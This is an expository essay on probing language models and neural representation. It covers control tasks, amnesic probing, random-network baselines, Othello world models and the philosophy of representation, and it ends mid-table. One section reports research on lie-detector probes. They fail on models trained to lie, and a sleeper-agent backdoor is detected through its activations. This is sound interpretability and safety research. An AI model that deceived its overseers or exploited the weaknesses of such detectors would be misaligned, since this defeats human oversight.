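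In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last of the 12 layers of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The probe chose among 12 broad parts of speech and was right for 92 per cent of words, compared with 32 per cent for always guessing the most common one. A researcher might describe this result as "layer 12 encodes part of speech". That is true in the sense that an observer can decode parts of speech from the layer, but readers may also conclude that BERT computed them and uses them.

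### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe can score well by memorizing words. If a layer's vector identifies the word as "walk", the probe can learn that "walk" is a verb, an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). The probe's accuracy would then be weak evidence that the network had worked out the word's role in the sentence.

To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this "control task", so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are their results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, another language model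 from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units did only a tenth of a point better than the linear one on real tags but more than 21 points better on random tags, so most of its extra power went into memorizing. Even the linear probe learned much of the random tagging.

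Selectivity can also change which layer seems better for a task. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word a vector belongs to, so a probe there can rely more on memory.

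Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the choice between a layer that encodes the tags and a probe that has learned the task as a "false dichotomy". They interpret "how much the layer encodes" as the mutual information between the tag T and the vector R. Nobody can calculate this exactly, but a probe gives a lower limit:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

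H(T) is the initial uncertainty about the tag, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct tag. A better probe has a lower average surprisal, which brings the limit closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, because a simple one will underestimate the information.

For English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits, and a probe on a multilingual version of BERT reduced it to 0.23. A probe given only a fixed vector for each word, whatever the sentence, reduced it to 0.39. BERT's use of context therefore removed a further 0.16 bits, or about 4 per cent of the original uncertainty. For grammatical relations between words, the largest gain from context in any of the 11 languages tested was 12 per cent.

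Pimentel and colleagues also proved that if BERT gives different vectors to different sentences, as it almost certainly does, the vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentences do. This follows from the data processing inequality, because in principle someone could reconstruct each sentence from its vectors. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about English and reveal nothing about BERT, which is the same difficulty as with dogs and the retina.

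They also criticized control tasks, because random tagging gives a word such as "love" a single tag, although in real English it can be a noun or a verb, and because selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that gets labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method reached 74 per cent on random tags, which casts doubt on the assumption that only a probe's own capacity can account for success on a control task.

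The proof is a good reason to stop using "encodes" for the mere presence of information, since by that standard a layer encodes every property of the sentence. Control tasks are still useful because they help show how easily a probe can extract a property. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction matters and say that it needs a proper definition. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a definition based on the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that relies on a long list of memorized words takes more bits to describe than an equally accurate one that uses a simple rule.

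### Dead salmon and random networks

Researchers can also keep the probe and replace the network with an untrained one. When Hewitt and Liang put layers with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe still tagged 96.3 per cent of words correctly. ELMo's trained layers improved on that by less than one percentage point.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Several methods for interpreting artificial networks also produce plausible findings when the network's weights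 are random.

In the proposed test, researchers train the same kind of probe on the real network and on B copies with random weights. If k of the copies do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the real network and about 0.08 if seven do. The test gave these results for three properties:

- **Whether a film review is positive:** Probes on every layer of BERT easily beat guessing, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random copies.
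- **Part of speech:** Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
- **The latitude and longitude of places:** In a small model called Pythia-160m, a probe could predict about 45 per cent of the variation from the word vectors alone, before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end. The trained layers did better than that, most clearly near the end of the network.

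Random networks do so well partly because they still give each word a recognizable vector. A probe can learn from these vectors which words are usually nouns, or that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. Layers that fail the test may therefore contain a lot of information about parts of speech, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence that training put it there. The result for film reviews is also inconclusive, because the experiment used only 1,000 sentences and BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

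### Removing what the probe found

Even if training made a property easy to decode, later layers may ignore it. Elazar and colleagues tested this by deleting the property and checking whether BERT became worse at predicting words, a method they called amnesic probing. To delete it, they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used from every vector, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do noticeably better than guessing the most common label.

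Removing a direction w from a vector h means subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

Here h·w is the measurement of h along w. For the vector (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), h·w is the 2.6 calculated earlier, and w·w is 1. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) leaves (1.44, −1.08). The measurement along the direction is now 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0, so a probe that used this direction can no longer detect anything along it.

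Any large change to the vectors might harm the network, so Elazar and colleagues also tried removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly, partly because the word to be predicted was visible in its input. The figures below are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Words predicted after removal | After random removal |
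|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the boundaries of phrases fairly well, yet removing the information about those boundaries did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property would harm BERT's word predictions, though six is a small number for a correlation.

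Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to which layers mattered. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing information about broad parts of speech harmed predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could decode that information accurately only towards the last layers.

The fall to 12.3 per cent, however, exaggerates how much BERT depends on detailed parts of speech. The removal took out 585 directions from vectors with only 768 entries. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and had to remove 765 directions. Removing 765 directions at random left BERT with 4.9 per cent accuracy, lower than the 14.6 per cent after the targeted removal, so the comparison gave no evidence that BERT used the property.

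They then tried two more precise methods, which each removed only 45 directions, one per tag. Accuracy fell to 65 per cent with one method and 71 with the other, but stayed at about 94 when they removed 45 random directions. When they gave the correct tags back to the altered model, accuracy recovered to about 97 per cent. This is better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, although the effect is much smaller than the original experiment suggested.

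If removing a property changes nothing, that does not prove that the network does not use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which units A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching off one unit has no effect because the other still copies the input. Something similar could be true of phrase boundaries in BERT, or earlier layers might already have used them. Elazar and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. When they hid the word, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did reduce accuracy.

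### Probes for truth

A probe may also pick up something that merely correlates with the concept in the training examples. This is a particular worry for probes meant to detect whether a language model takes a statement to be true, because people hope to use them to catch models lying.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt one such probe for the language model LLaMA 30b. They trained it on true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities, then tested it on a subject left out of the training. On scientific facts, it was right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. When they negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than chance.

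Negating a statement reverses its truth value, so a probe that ignored the negation would fall from about 82 per cent accuracy to about 18. The actual results were better than that but fell short of success. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had probably learned some feature that matched truth in the training examples but not elsewhere. That feature may be whether the words belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without the negation. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data for new probes raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

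Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that when a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on the negated versions, the fault lies in the language model and not in the probe. They tested such probes in eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable of the eight.

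But the standard for success was low. Bao and colleagues measured the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and they counted anything higher as a success. The comparison with a random network was much clearer, since on statements about animals the probes scored 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights. Training had therefore produced something that separates true statements about animals from false ones, but this comparison doesn't show whether that something is truth or only a correlate of it.

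Some newer probes learn from both affirmative and negated statements, so they are less likely to fail on negation, but other differences from their training data still cause errors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception and finds that they differ mainly in their training data, which affects how well they distinguish the concept from others that occur with it. For example, a probe trained on plain factual statements can perform poorly when the model is in a chat.

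A lie detector also has to work on models that have learned to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested two activation probes and other detectors on 31 models prompted to lie. The detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The researchers then tested models that had learned to lie through training, and checked that these models believed the opposite of what they said. Both probes did much worse on these models. The researchers conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

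### What a well-controlled probe establishes

Many of these precautions are now standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers report control tasks, use the simplest probe that will do, and check that results hold across random seeds and data splits. It also recommends a causal test before claiming that a network uses a property, and cautions that a probe's failure does not show that the property is missing.

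Researchers have to choose a control that rules out the shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that take internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predict whether transplanting a state will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the result. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, so they were using information beyond position.

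Suppose a linear probe on layer 12 tags words accurately in new sentences, including kinds of text that were not in its training data. Suppose it also does much worse on random tags and clearly beats the same kind of probe on networks with random weights. "Layer 12 encodes part of speech" then means specifically that training has arranged the layer's activations so that weighted sums of them distinguish nouns from verbs, at least in the kinds of text tested. Units in the next layer also compute weighted sums, so the network could use the distinction with little further computation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats linear decoding as a test of whether information is usable, and treats actual use as a separate matter. The probe does not show whether the network uses the distinction, or how the earlier layers produced this arrangement.

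People who only want a warning signal may not need to know any of that. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. The experimenters took the model's average activations when the answer to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" was yes, and subtracted the average when it was no. Measuring activations along the resulting direction distinguished inputs with the trigger from those without it, with an AUROC above 0.99. This warning signal can be useful even if the model never uses that direction, but it has to keep working on models its designers have not tested. The probes that Cooney and colleagues tried on models trained to lie failed to do this.

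## What "represent" adds to "encode"

A good probe can show that training has arranged a layer's activations so that nouns and verbs are easy to tell apart. Researchers who say that the layer *represents* nouns seem to claim more. A representation stands for something, and so it can be wrong, as a city map is when it shows a bridge that has collapsed. A runner's pulse carries information about her speed, but it is hard to see how a pulse could be wrong about anything.

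### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues compare what neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers mean by "representation". They find four aspects that matter more to some of these groups than to others: whether an internal state carries information about something, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format the system could use, and whether the system actually uses it.

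Information can be in a usable format without being useful, or the reverse. For a rat looking for cheese in a maze, the texture of the walls is useless information, even if a simple decoder could read it from the rat's neurons. It becomes useful if the rat decides to climb out. The retina's information about dogs is useful but not yet in a usable format.

Baker and colleagues use the four aspects to describe three concepts of representation, which they call levels. Heart rate is a hard case for all three concepts. Suppose a woman who is about to give a speech has a pulse of 110 instead of her usual 70. Does her pulse represent her excitement?

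Baker and colleagues describe a concept that counts any internal state carrying information as a representation. This concept suits computer scientists who want to study a layer's mathematical properties without arguing about whether its activations are "really" representations. But it makes "represent" mean the same as "encode" in its weakest sense, so even green leaves represent past sunlight, because they carry information about it.

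If a representation has to be usable, the answer depends on what the researcher assumes. The woman might want to calm down before she speaks, so the information is relevant to one of her goals, and a pulse is easy to count. But her pulse, like the runner's, could have other causes, and a reader that knew only the pulse could not rule them out. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this concept gives no way to decide which goals and readers to assume.

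If something has to use the pulse, an experiment could help show whether anything does. She might feel her heart pounding, conclude that she is nervous and start to breathe slowly. A drug that sped up her heart without exciting her should then make her breathe slowly too. But a faster pulse also sends more blood to her muscles, which could change how she moves even if nothing in her treats the pulse as a sign of excitement. So changing a state has to change behaviour in a way that would make sense if the state stood for the thing in question, as slow breathing makes sense for someone who is nervous. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish a stroke that disrupts a frog's hunting from stimulating just the right neurons and making the frog hunt a worm that isn't there.

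They do not rank the three concepts, because each leaves out something that matters to some researchers. A person who has memorized a foreign phrase without understanding it has stored information that does not yet affect how she responds to the language, though it will help her if she later learns the language. Defining representation by actual use excludes this case. In an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some researchers said they thought about representation in terms of use but published on usability, or thought about usability but published on information. Nobody reported the reverse. The poll covered only people who stopped at a poster, but the pattern resembles what Krakauer and colleagues complained about in filler verbs, which suggest more than an experiment has found.

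### Ripe apples and red apples

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence for a neural representation along four dimensions. In their example, a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, while researchers record a neural response r that they think represents ripeness, s. Any other feature, such as colour, is n. Three of the dimensions use the same measures of information and uncertainty as before:

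sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the response's variation that ripeness accounts for. Among equally ripe apples, invariance is 1 if colour makes no difference to the response, and 0 if colour accounts for all of the response's variation.

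Suppose a neuron fires for red apples but not for green ones. Of 50 ripe apples, 45 are red, and of 50 unripe apples, 5 are red. The neuron's firing therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about ripeness. The uncertainty about ripeness and the uncertainty about firing are each 1 bit, so the neuron's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.53, and a researcher who ignored colour might report that it represents ripeness. But its invariance to colour is 0, and among the green apples its firing carries no information about which are ripe. Pohl and colleagues recommend repeating such an experiment with a variety that can be green when ripe.

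These measures also capture what later visual areas add to the retina's response. Sensitivity to "dog" cannot increase along the pathway, but specificity and invariance for complex features tend to increase, so a later area may respond to a dog in much the same way whichever direction the dog faces.

The fourth dimension, functionality, is whether the brain uses the response. Correlation alone cannot establish this. Activity might spill over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision, and that area would then carry information about both the apple's ripeness and the participant's choice. Experimenters get better evidence by changing the response directly. In one experiment, stimulating neurons in a monkey's visual cortex that respond most strongly to a certain direction of motion shifted the monkey's reports of what it saw toward that direction.

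### How an internal state can be wrong

Pohl and colleagues allow that a representation may often be inaccurate. Someone who knows little about trees may take a hornbeam for a beech, and the brain state he has for "beech" will have low sensitivity to species. But the same state might correlate very well with smooth grey bark, which both trees have. If a state represented whatever it correlated with best, this one would represent smooth grey bark, and he would not have made a mistake.

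Correlation alone cannot account for misrepresentation, because whenever a state occurs in the "wrong" circumstances, one can add those circumstances to the list of things it stands for. Baker and colleagues give the example of people who see a face in an electrical outlet. If a brain area responded identically to faces and outlets, it would carry reliable information about "face or outlet", and responding to an outlet would not be an error.

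They also describe glasses that reverse left and right. Suppose an object is equally likely to be on either side, and a person's visual system is in one state when the object is on the left and another when it is on the right. The state carries 1 bit about the object's position. When she puts on the glasses, the two states swap, but the state still carries 1 bit because each one goes with one side. At first she reaches to the wrong side. Once she is used to the glasses, the same state leads her hand to the correct side, although its correlation with the object has not changed since she put them on. The mistake therefore depends on how she uses the state as well as on what causes it.

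On this view, a state misrepresents when it leads to behaviour that would be appropriate in a situation other than the actual one. Someone who closes a hand on empty air, for example, acts as if an object were there. But "appropriate" needs a standard, and some philosophers get one from biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts, and a heart that fails to pump still has this function. Ruth Millikan applies the same idea to representations. When certain neurons fire, a frog snaps at whatever is in front of it. Such snaps helped the frog's ancestors survive because they often caught food. The firing therefore represents food, and it misrepresents a cardboard worm even if every cardboard worm triggers it. In Nicholas Shea's version, a state can also acquire a function through learning during an animal's life.

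This account allows for states that are wrong most of the time. If a rabbit runs from a rustling bush ten times and there is a fox behind it once, the state that makes the rabbit run correlates poorly with foxes. That state can still stand for a predator, because escaping from real predators kept the rabbit's ancestors alive. False alarms used only a little of their energy.

The weakness is that a history may fit more than one description. Philosophers still disagree about whether the frog's neurons stand for food or for small moving objects. Small moving objects were usually food in the ancestors' environment, so selection favoured responding to both. If the neurons stand for small moving objects, the frog that snaps at moving cardboard has represented it correctly, even though it gets no food.

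### Ramsey's question about the job

Function gives a standard for failure, but it doesn't explain why some failures are misrepresentations. A diseased heart, for example, fails at its function, yet nobody says it misrepresents anything. The philosopher William Ramsey frames this difficulty as a "job description challenge". He asks people who call an internal state a representation to explain how it does the job of one, beyond responding to some things and causing others.

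An engineer puts a strip in a thermostat to respond to temperature and close a circuit. We can explain how the strip turns on the furnace by describing how it bends. We learn nothing more about the strip by adding that the bend represents the temperature. Ramsey thinks the same is true of a neuron that fires when an edge appears and makes other neurons fire, because it only passes a causal influence along.

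In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) also asks what a theory of the mind without representations would look like. It would still have internal states that respond to inputs and help cause behaviour. By current usage those states would count as representations, so a purely mechanical theory of the mind becomes almost impossible to conceive. He takes this as a sign that the word has lost its content. He compares the notion of representation to the celestial spheres, which in Ptolemy's astronomy held the stars in formation as they circled the earth. Copernicus kept the spheres even though his stars stood still and no longer needed them.

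A reasonable reply is that some internal states do more than a thermostat's strip. A mouse that walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north of its burrow in the dark can then head straight home. It cannot see or smell the burrow, so something inside it must keep track of the distance and direction it has travelled. If an experimenter slid the mouse 2 metres further east without its noticing, it would still travel 3 metres west and 4 metres south, and end up 2 metres east of the burrow. The size and direction of the mistake follow from the claim that an internal state stands for the mouse's position. Ramsey accepts internal maps and models as representations. He thinks they belong to classical theories, which explain thinking as computation over symbols, and that most newer theories use the word "representation" for states that don't function as representations.

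John Krakauer and Ramsey have since made a similar objection to a 2024 version of the framework by Pohl and colleagues. Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that, for Krakauer and Ramsey, a "causal mediator", a state that merely links a stimulus to a response, would explain and predict as much as a representation. The monkey's motion-sensitive neurons pass the test of functionality, but so would a mediator. Krakauer and Ramsey want evidence of how higher-level computations "consume" the state. The thermostat supports their objection, since its strip is sensitive to temperature and the furnace depends on the strip.

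### How researchers use the word

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed researchers to test how they apply the word. They sent more than 14,000 emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. They analyzed responses from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, the vast majority of whom agreed that cognition involves representations.

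Participants read about experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures of things such as faces. They then rated, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), six statements: that the response represented the picture, carried information about it, was about it, responded to it, processed it or identified it. Favela and Machery varied the story to see what affected the ratings.

| What the story varied | Effect on "represents" |
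|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area responded | Little or none |
| The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists agreed more when it was only faces, but the difference was small; neuroscientists showed no significant difference |
| The area merely correlated with faces, or also belonged to a larger network | No significant effect |

In the first of these studies, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain's response represented the picture. Their ratings clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposing camps. Participants were more willing to agree with "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about". In a fourth study, a brain area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject descriptions of this as an error, including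 that the area had misrepresented the house. Philosophers were less reluctant to accept such descriptions.

Favela and Machery conclude that the scientists' concept is imprecise and may not distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke, which carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it. They treat the agreement on "processes" as a sign that researchers are comfortable with causal language. But "processes" is also on Craver's list, and researchers may accept it easily because it commits them to little.

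Researchers can also give neutral answers without being confused. Someone who reserves "represents" for states that the brain uses should hesitate to apply it to a bare correlation. The third study was meant to supply evidence of use, but learning that an area belongs to a network does not establish that the network uses the area's response to recognize faces. Ben Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, adds that the study tested only whether an area's causal role in a network matters, not whether a function of Millikan's kind does. He suggests comparing activity in a small process found in one species with activity in a large, evolutionarily old process.

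The philosopher Andrew Richmond (2023), in *Commentary: Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, accepts the survey's results but not the conclusion that scientists should reform or eliminate the concept. The survey tested how people classify brain activity as representing or not representing, but a concept can be useful even when people don't use it to classify anything. For example, engineers model traffic with the equations for fluids, and asking them whether traffic is a fluid would reveal little about why the equations help.

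### Whether to keep the word

In a podcast discussion of the survey (Middlebrooks, 2025, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*), Krakauer argues that mental representations are real because patients can lose them. A disease such as Alzheimer's can take away a person's capacity for meaningful thought, which the person must have had in order to lose. But he objects, as in his 2026 interview, to using the same word for neural activity. He notes that physiologists studying the stretch reflex rarely say that a sensor in a muscle "represents" its position, yet they do use the word when they find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex. Edouard Machery replies that researchers could test this claim by analysing published papers.

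Other realists also defend representations in neurons. Their main arguments, as Richmond reports them in *What is a theory of neural representation for?*, are that scientists have observed and manipulated these states, and that it would be surprising if theories that rely on representations succeeded without describing the brain's structure accurately. Richmond thinks these arguments establish only that the states exist and have effects. Trees also exist and have effects, since people can stub a toe on one, but biologists have no strict definition of "tree" and ecology does not need one.

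Frances Egan thinks that when scientists say what a state represents, they are adding a gloss to a theory for practical reasons. The theory of unit B in the two-pixel network is just that it subtracts one brightness from the other. The gloss "it represents an edge" explains why the subtraction is useful to a system that has to find the boundaries of objects. If an engineer connected the same unit to two microphones, it would perform the same subtraction, but the gloss might be "it represents a sound on the left".

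The gloss connects a causal account to the ability scientists set out to explain, which they describe from the start in terms of success and failure. It also picks out one cause from a long chain. "Represents a fly" directs attention to the fly, although light from the fly must reach the frog's eye and affect many cells before the frog snaps. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that without such language neuroscientists would lack a convenient way to justify studying distant causes and ignoring the steps in between.

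Egan believes that neuroscientists usually mean something causal or informational when they say "represents". Machery objected that survey participants would then have treated "represents" like "responds to", and they did not. Philosophers have also raised a more general dilemma for Egan. If science could do without the gloss, she seems to agree with those who would eliminate representations, but if science needs it to explain why animals succeed, she seems to be a realist.

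Luis Favela would prefer to drop the word. The survey gives him some support, because researchers already accept causal and informational descriptions that could replace it. But Favela and Machery, in *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*, think that neither elimination nor reform is likely to succeed, and suggest that imprecision may be useful. Biologists in different fields can discuss genes partly because they do not insist on one definition. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go*, calls this "a sad fate" for an important concept. Rosa Cao, another participant in the podcast, would let each field keep its own usage as long as nobody switches meanings partway through an explanation.

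Richmond proposes that philosophers ask what the concept of representation helps scientists do, rather than what a representation is. He answers that it lets them use the structure of the world as a model of the brain. For example, researchers work out what a sliding pin and slot do in the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculations, by treating them as a representation of the moon's uneven motion. Similarly, someone who treats a mouse's internal state as if it were the mouse's position can use geometry to predict where the mouse will go, then look for neurons that carry out the calculation. On this account, the long dispute over whether a certain brain area represents faces or some broader category is about which tasks the area contributes to and which model of it works best.

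This explains why researchers find the word useful even for states that Ramsey would call mere links in a causal chain. It also means a neuroscientist who says "represents" should be able to say which structure in the world serves as the model and which steps in the brain correspond to it. Richmond's treatment of error is less convincing. He regards misrepresentations as departures from the pattern a model is meant to capture, which scientists may include or leave out depending on what they want to explain. That describes how scientists handle mistakes, but some mistakes do not depend on anyone's model, since a frog that kept snapping at cardboard would starve whether or not scientists studied it.

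## Testing the claim that a network represents a concept

A frog that snaps at cardboard gets no food, which is a reason to say that something in the frog was wrong. An artificial network instead has a task, such as predicting the next word, which it can do well or badly. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* uses the task as the standard of success and turns three conditions that many philosophers accept into experiments. On this account, a layer's activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information for its task, and if the activations could in principle be wrong about the property.

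### From conditions to experiments

A researcher can train a probe to check whether a network's activations carry information about a property. To check whether the network uses that information, Harding proposes reducing it, leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, and seeing whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. Removing the information that the subject is singular should move the split towards 50–50. If the model instead switches to "was" 99 per cent of the time, its predictions may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular, so the edit has probably disturbed something else, such as tense.

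Editing one property without changing the rest is hard because one vector carries information about many properties. In the earlier example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the vector (3, 1) left (1.44, −1.08). If a probe for some unrelated property measures along (1, 0), its reading falls from 3 to 1.44. Harding points out that the deletion method Elazar and colleagues used on BERT can do this kind of damage. To guard against it, researchers can train probes for other properties that might explain the output, and accept an edit only if those probes' predictions hardly change. Nobody can list every such property, so the evidence that the network uses a particular one comes in degrees. Where two properties always occur together, as with the frog's food and small moving objects, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

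The test for error starts with a case the network gets wrong. For example, BERT might judge "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher might suspect that its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations until part-of-speech probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the suspicion was probably right. The test requires activations that carry information about parts of speech, because otherwise there would be no error to correct.

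In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) says that part of a network represents a concept if it meets two conditions. The part becomes active for instances of the concept (coactivation), and removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions (functional role). For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer do ordinary sums without it. But a part that was active for every input and needed for every output would also meet both conditions. Harding's check on other properties would exclude it.

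Philosophers disagree about whether something must be capable of error to count as a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves out this requirement because a correct representation does not explain success by itself. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the requirement as redundant for its purposes, because it already requires beliefs to be accurate and behaviour to get worse as their accuracy falls. Yetman is right about the map, but testing for error has another use. Ramsey and Krakauer asked what a representation does that a mere link in a causal chain does not. An edit that repairs a specific mistake answers that question better than one that only changes the output.

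### A network trained on Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, with no board, colours or rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

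The network could not have done this by memorizing games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that begin with one opening, about a quarter of the possibilities, and its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 per cent. Yetman uses this result to argue against the idea that such networks are enormous look-up tables, since a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. But Yetman warns that behaviour cannot show what is inside the network, just as a driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route may have a map or may have tried every street.

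Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square on an Othello board was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time on every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. A powerful probe might itself have learned the rules of Othello, but the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on the random network, so training the network had made a large difference.

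In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network's activations distinguish discs belonging to the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's discs ("yours"). A linear probe trained with those labels classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

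The labels matter because the players alternate. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" (it belongs to the player about to move) and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then a disc is black when m × t = +1. No weighted sum of m and t can separate black from white, for the same reason that you couldn't tell from either lamp alone in the earlier example whether the two matched. A probe with a hidden layer can separate them because it can compute the product.

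Whether a network represents something linearly depends partly on how people describe that thing. Nanda and colleagues imagine a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects, so its activation is 9 when the objects are 3 metres apart. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity.

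A probe could also score well just because most discs keep their original colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by scoring a board on which no disc ever changes colour, then measuring how much of the gap between that score and a perfect one a probe closes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.99 and closed 92 per cent of the gap. The network's activations therefore carry information about the flips as well as about where people have moved. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also reports evidence that seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, learn the board when retrained on the game.

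### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a changed disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed three moves, they took the network's top three. An illegal move among them counted as two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the legal move it displaced. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations.

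| Edit | Errors per position without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc in small steps, ordinary boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
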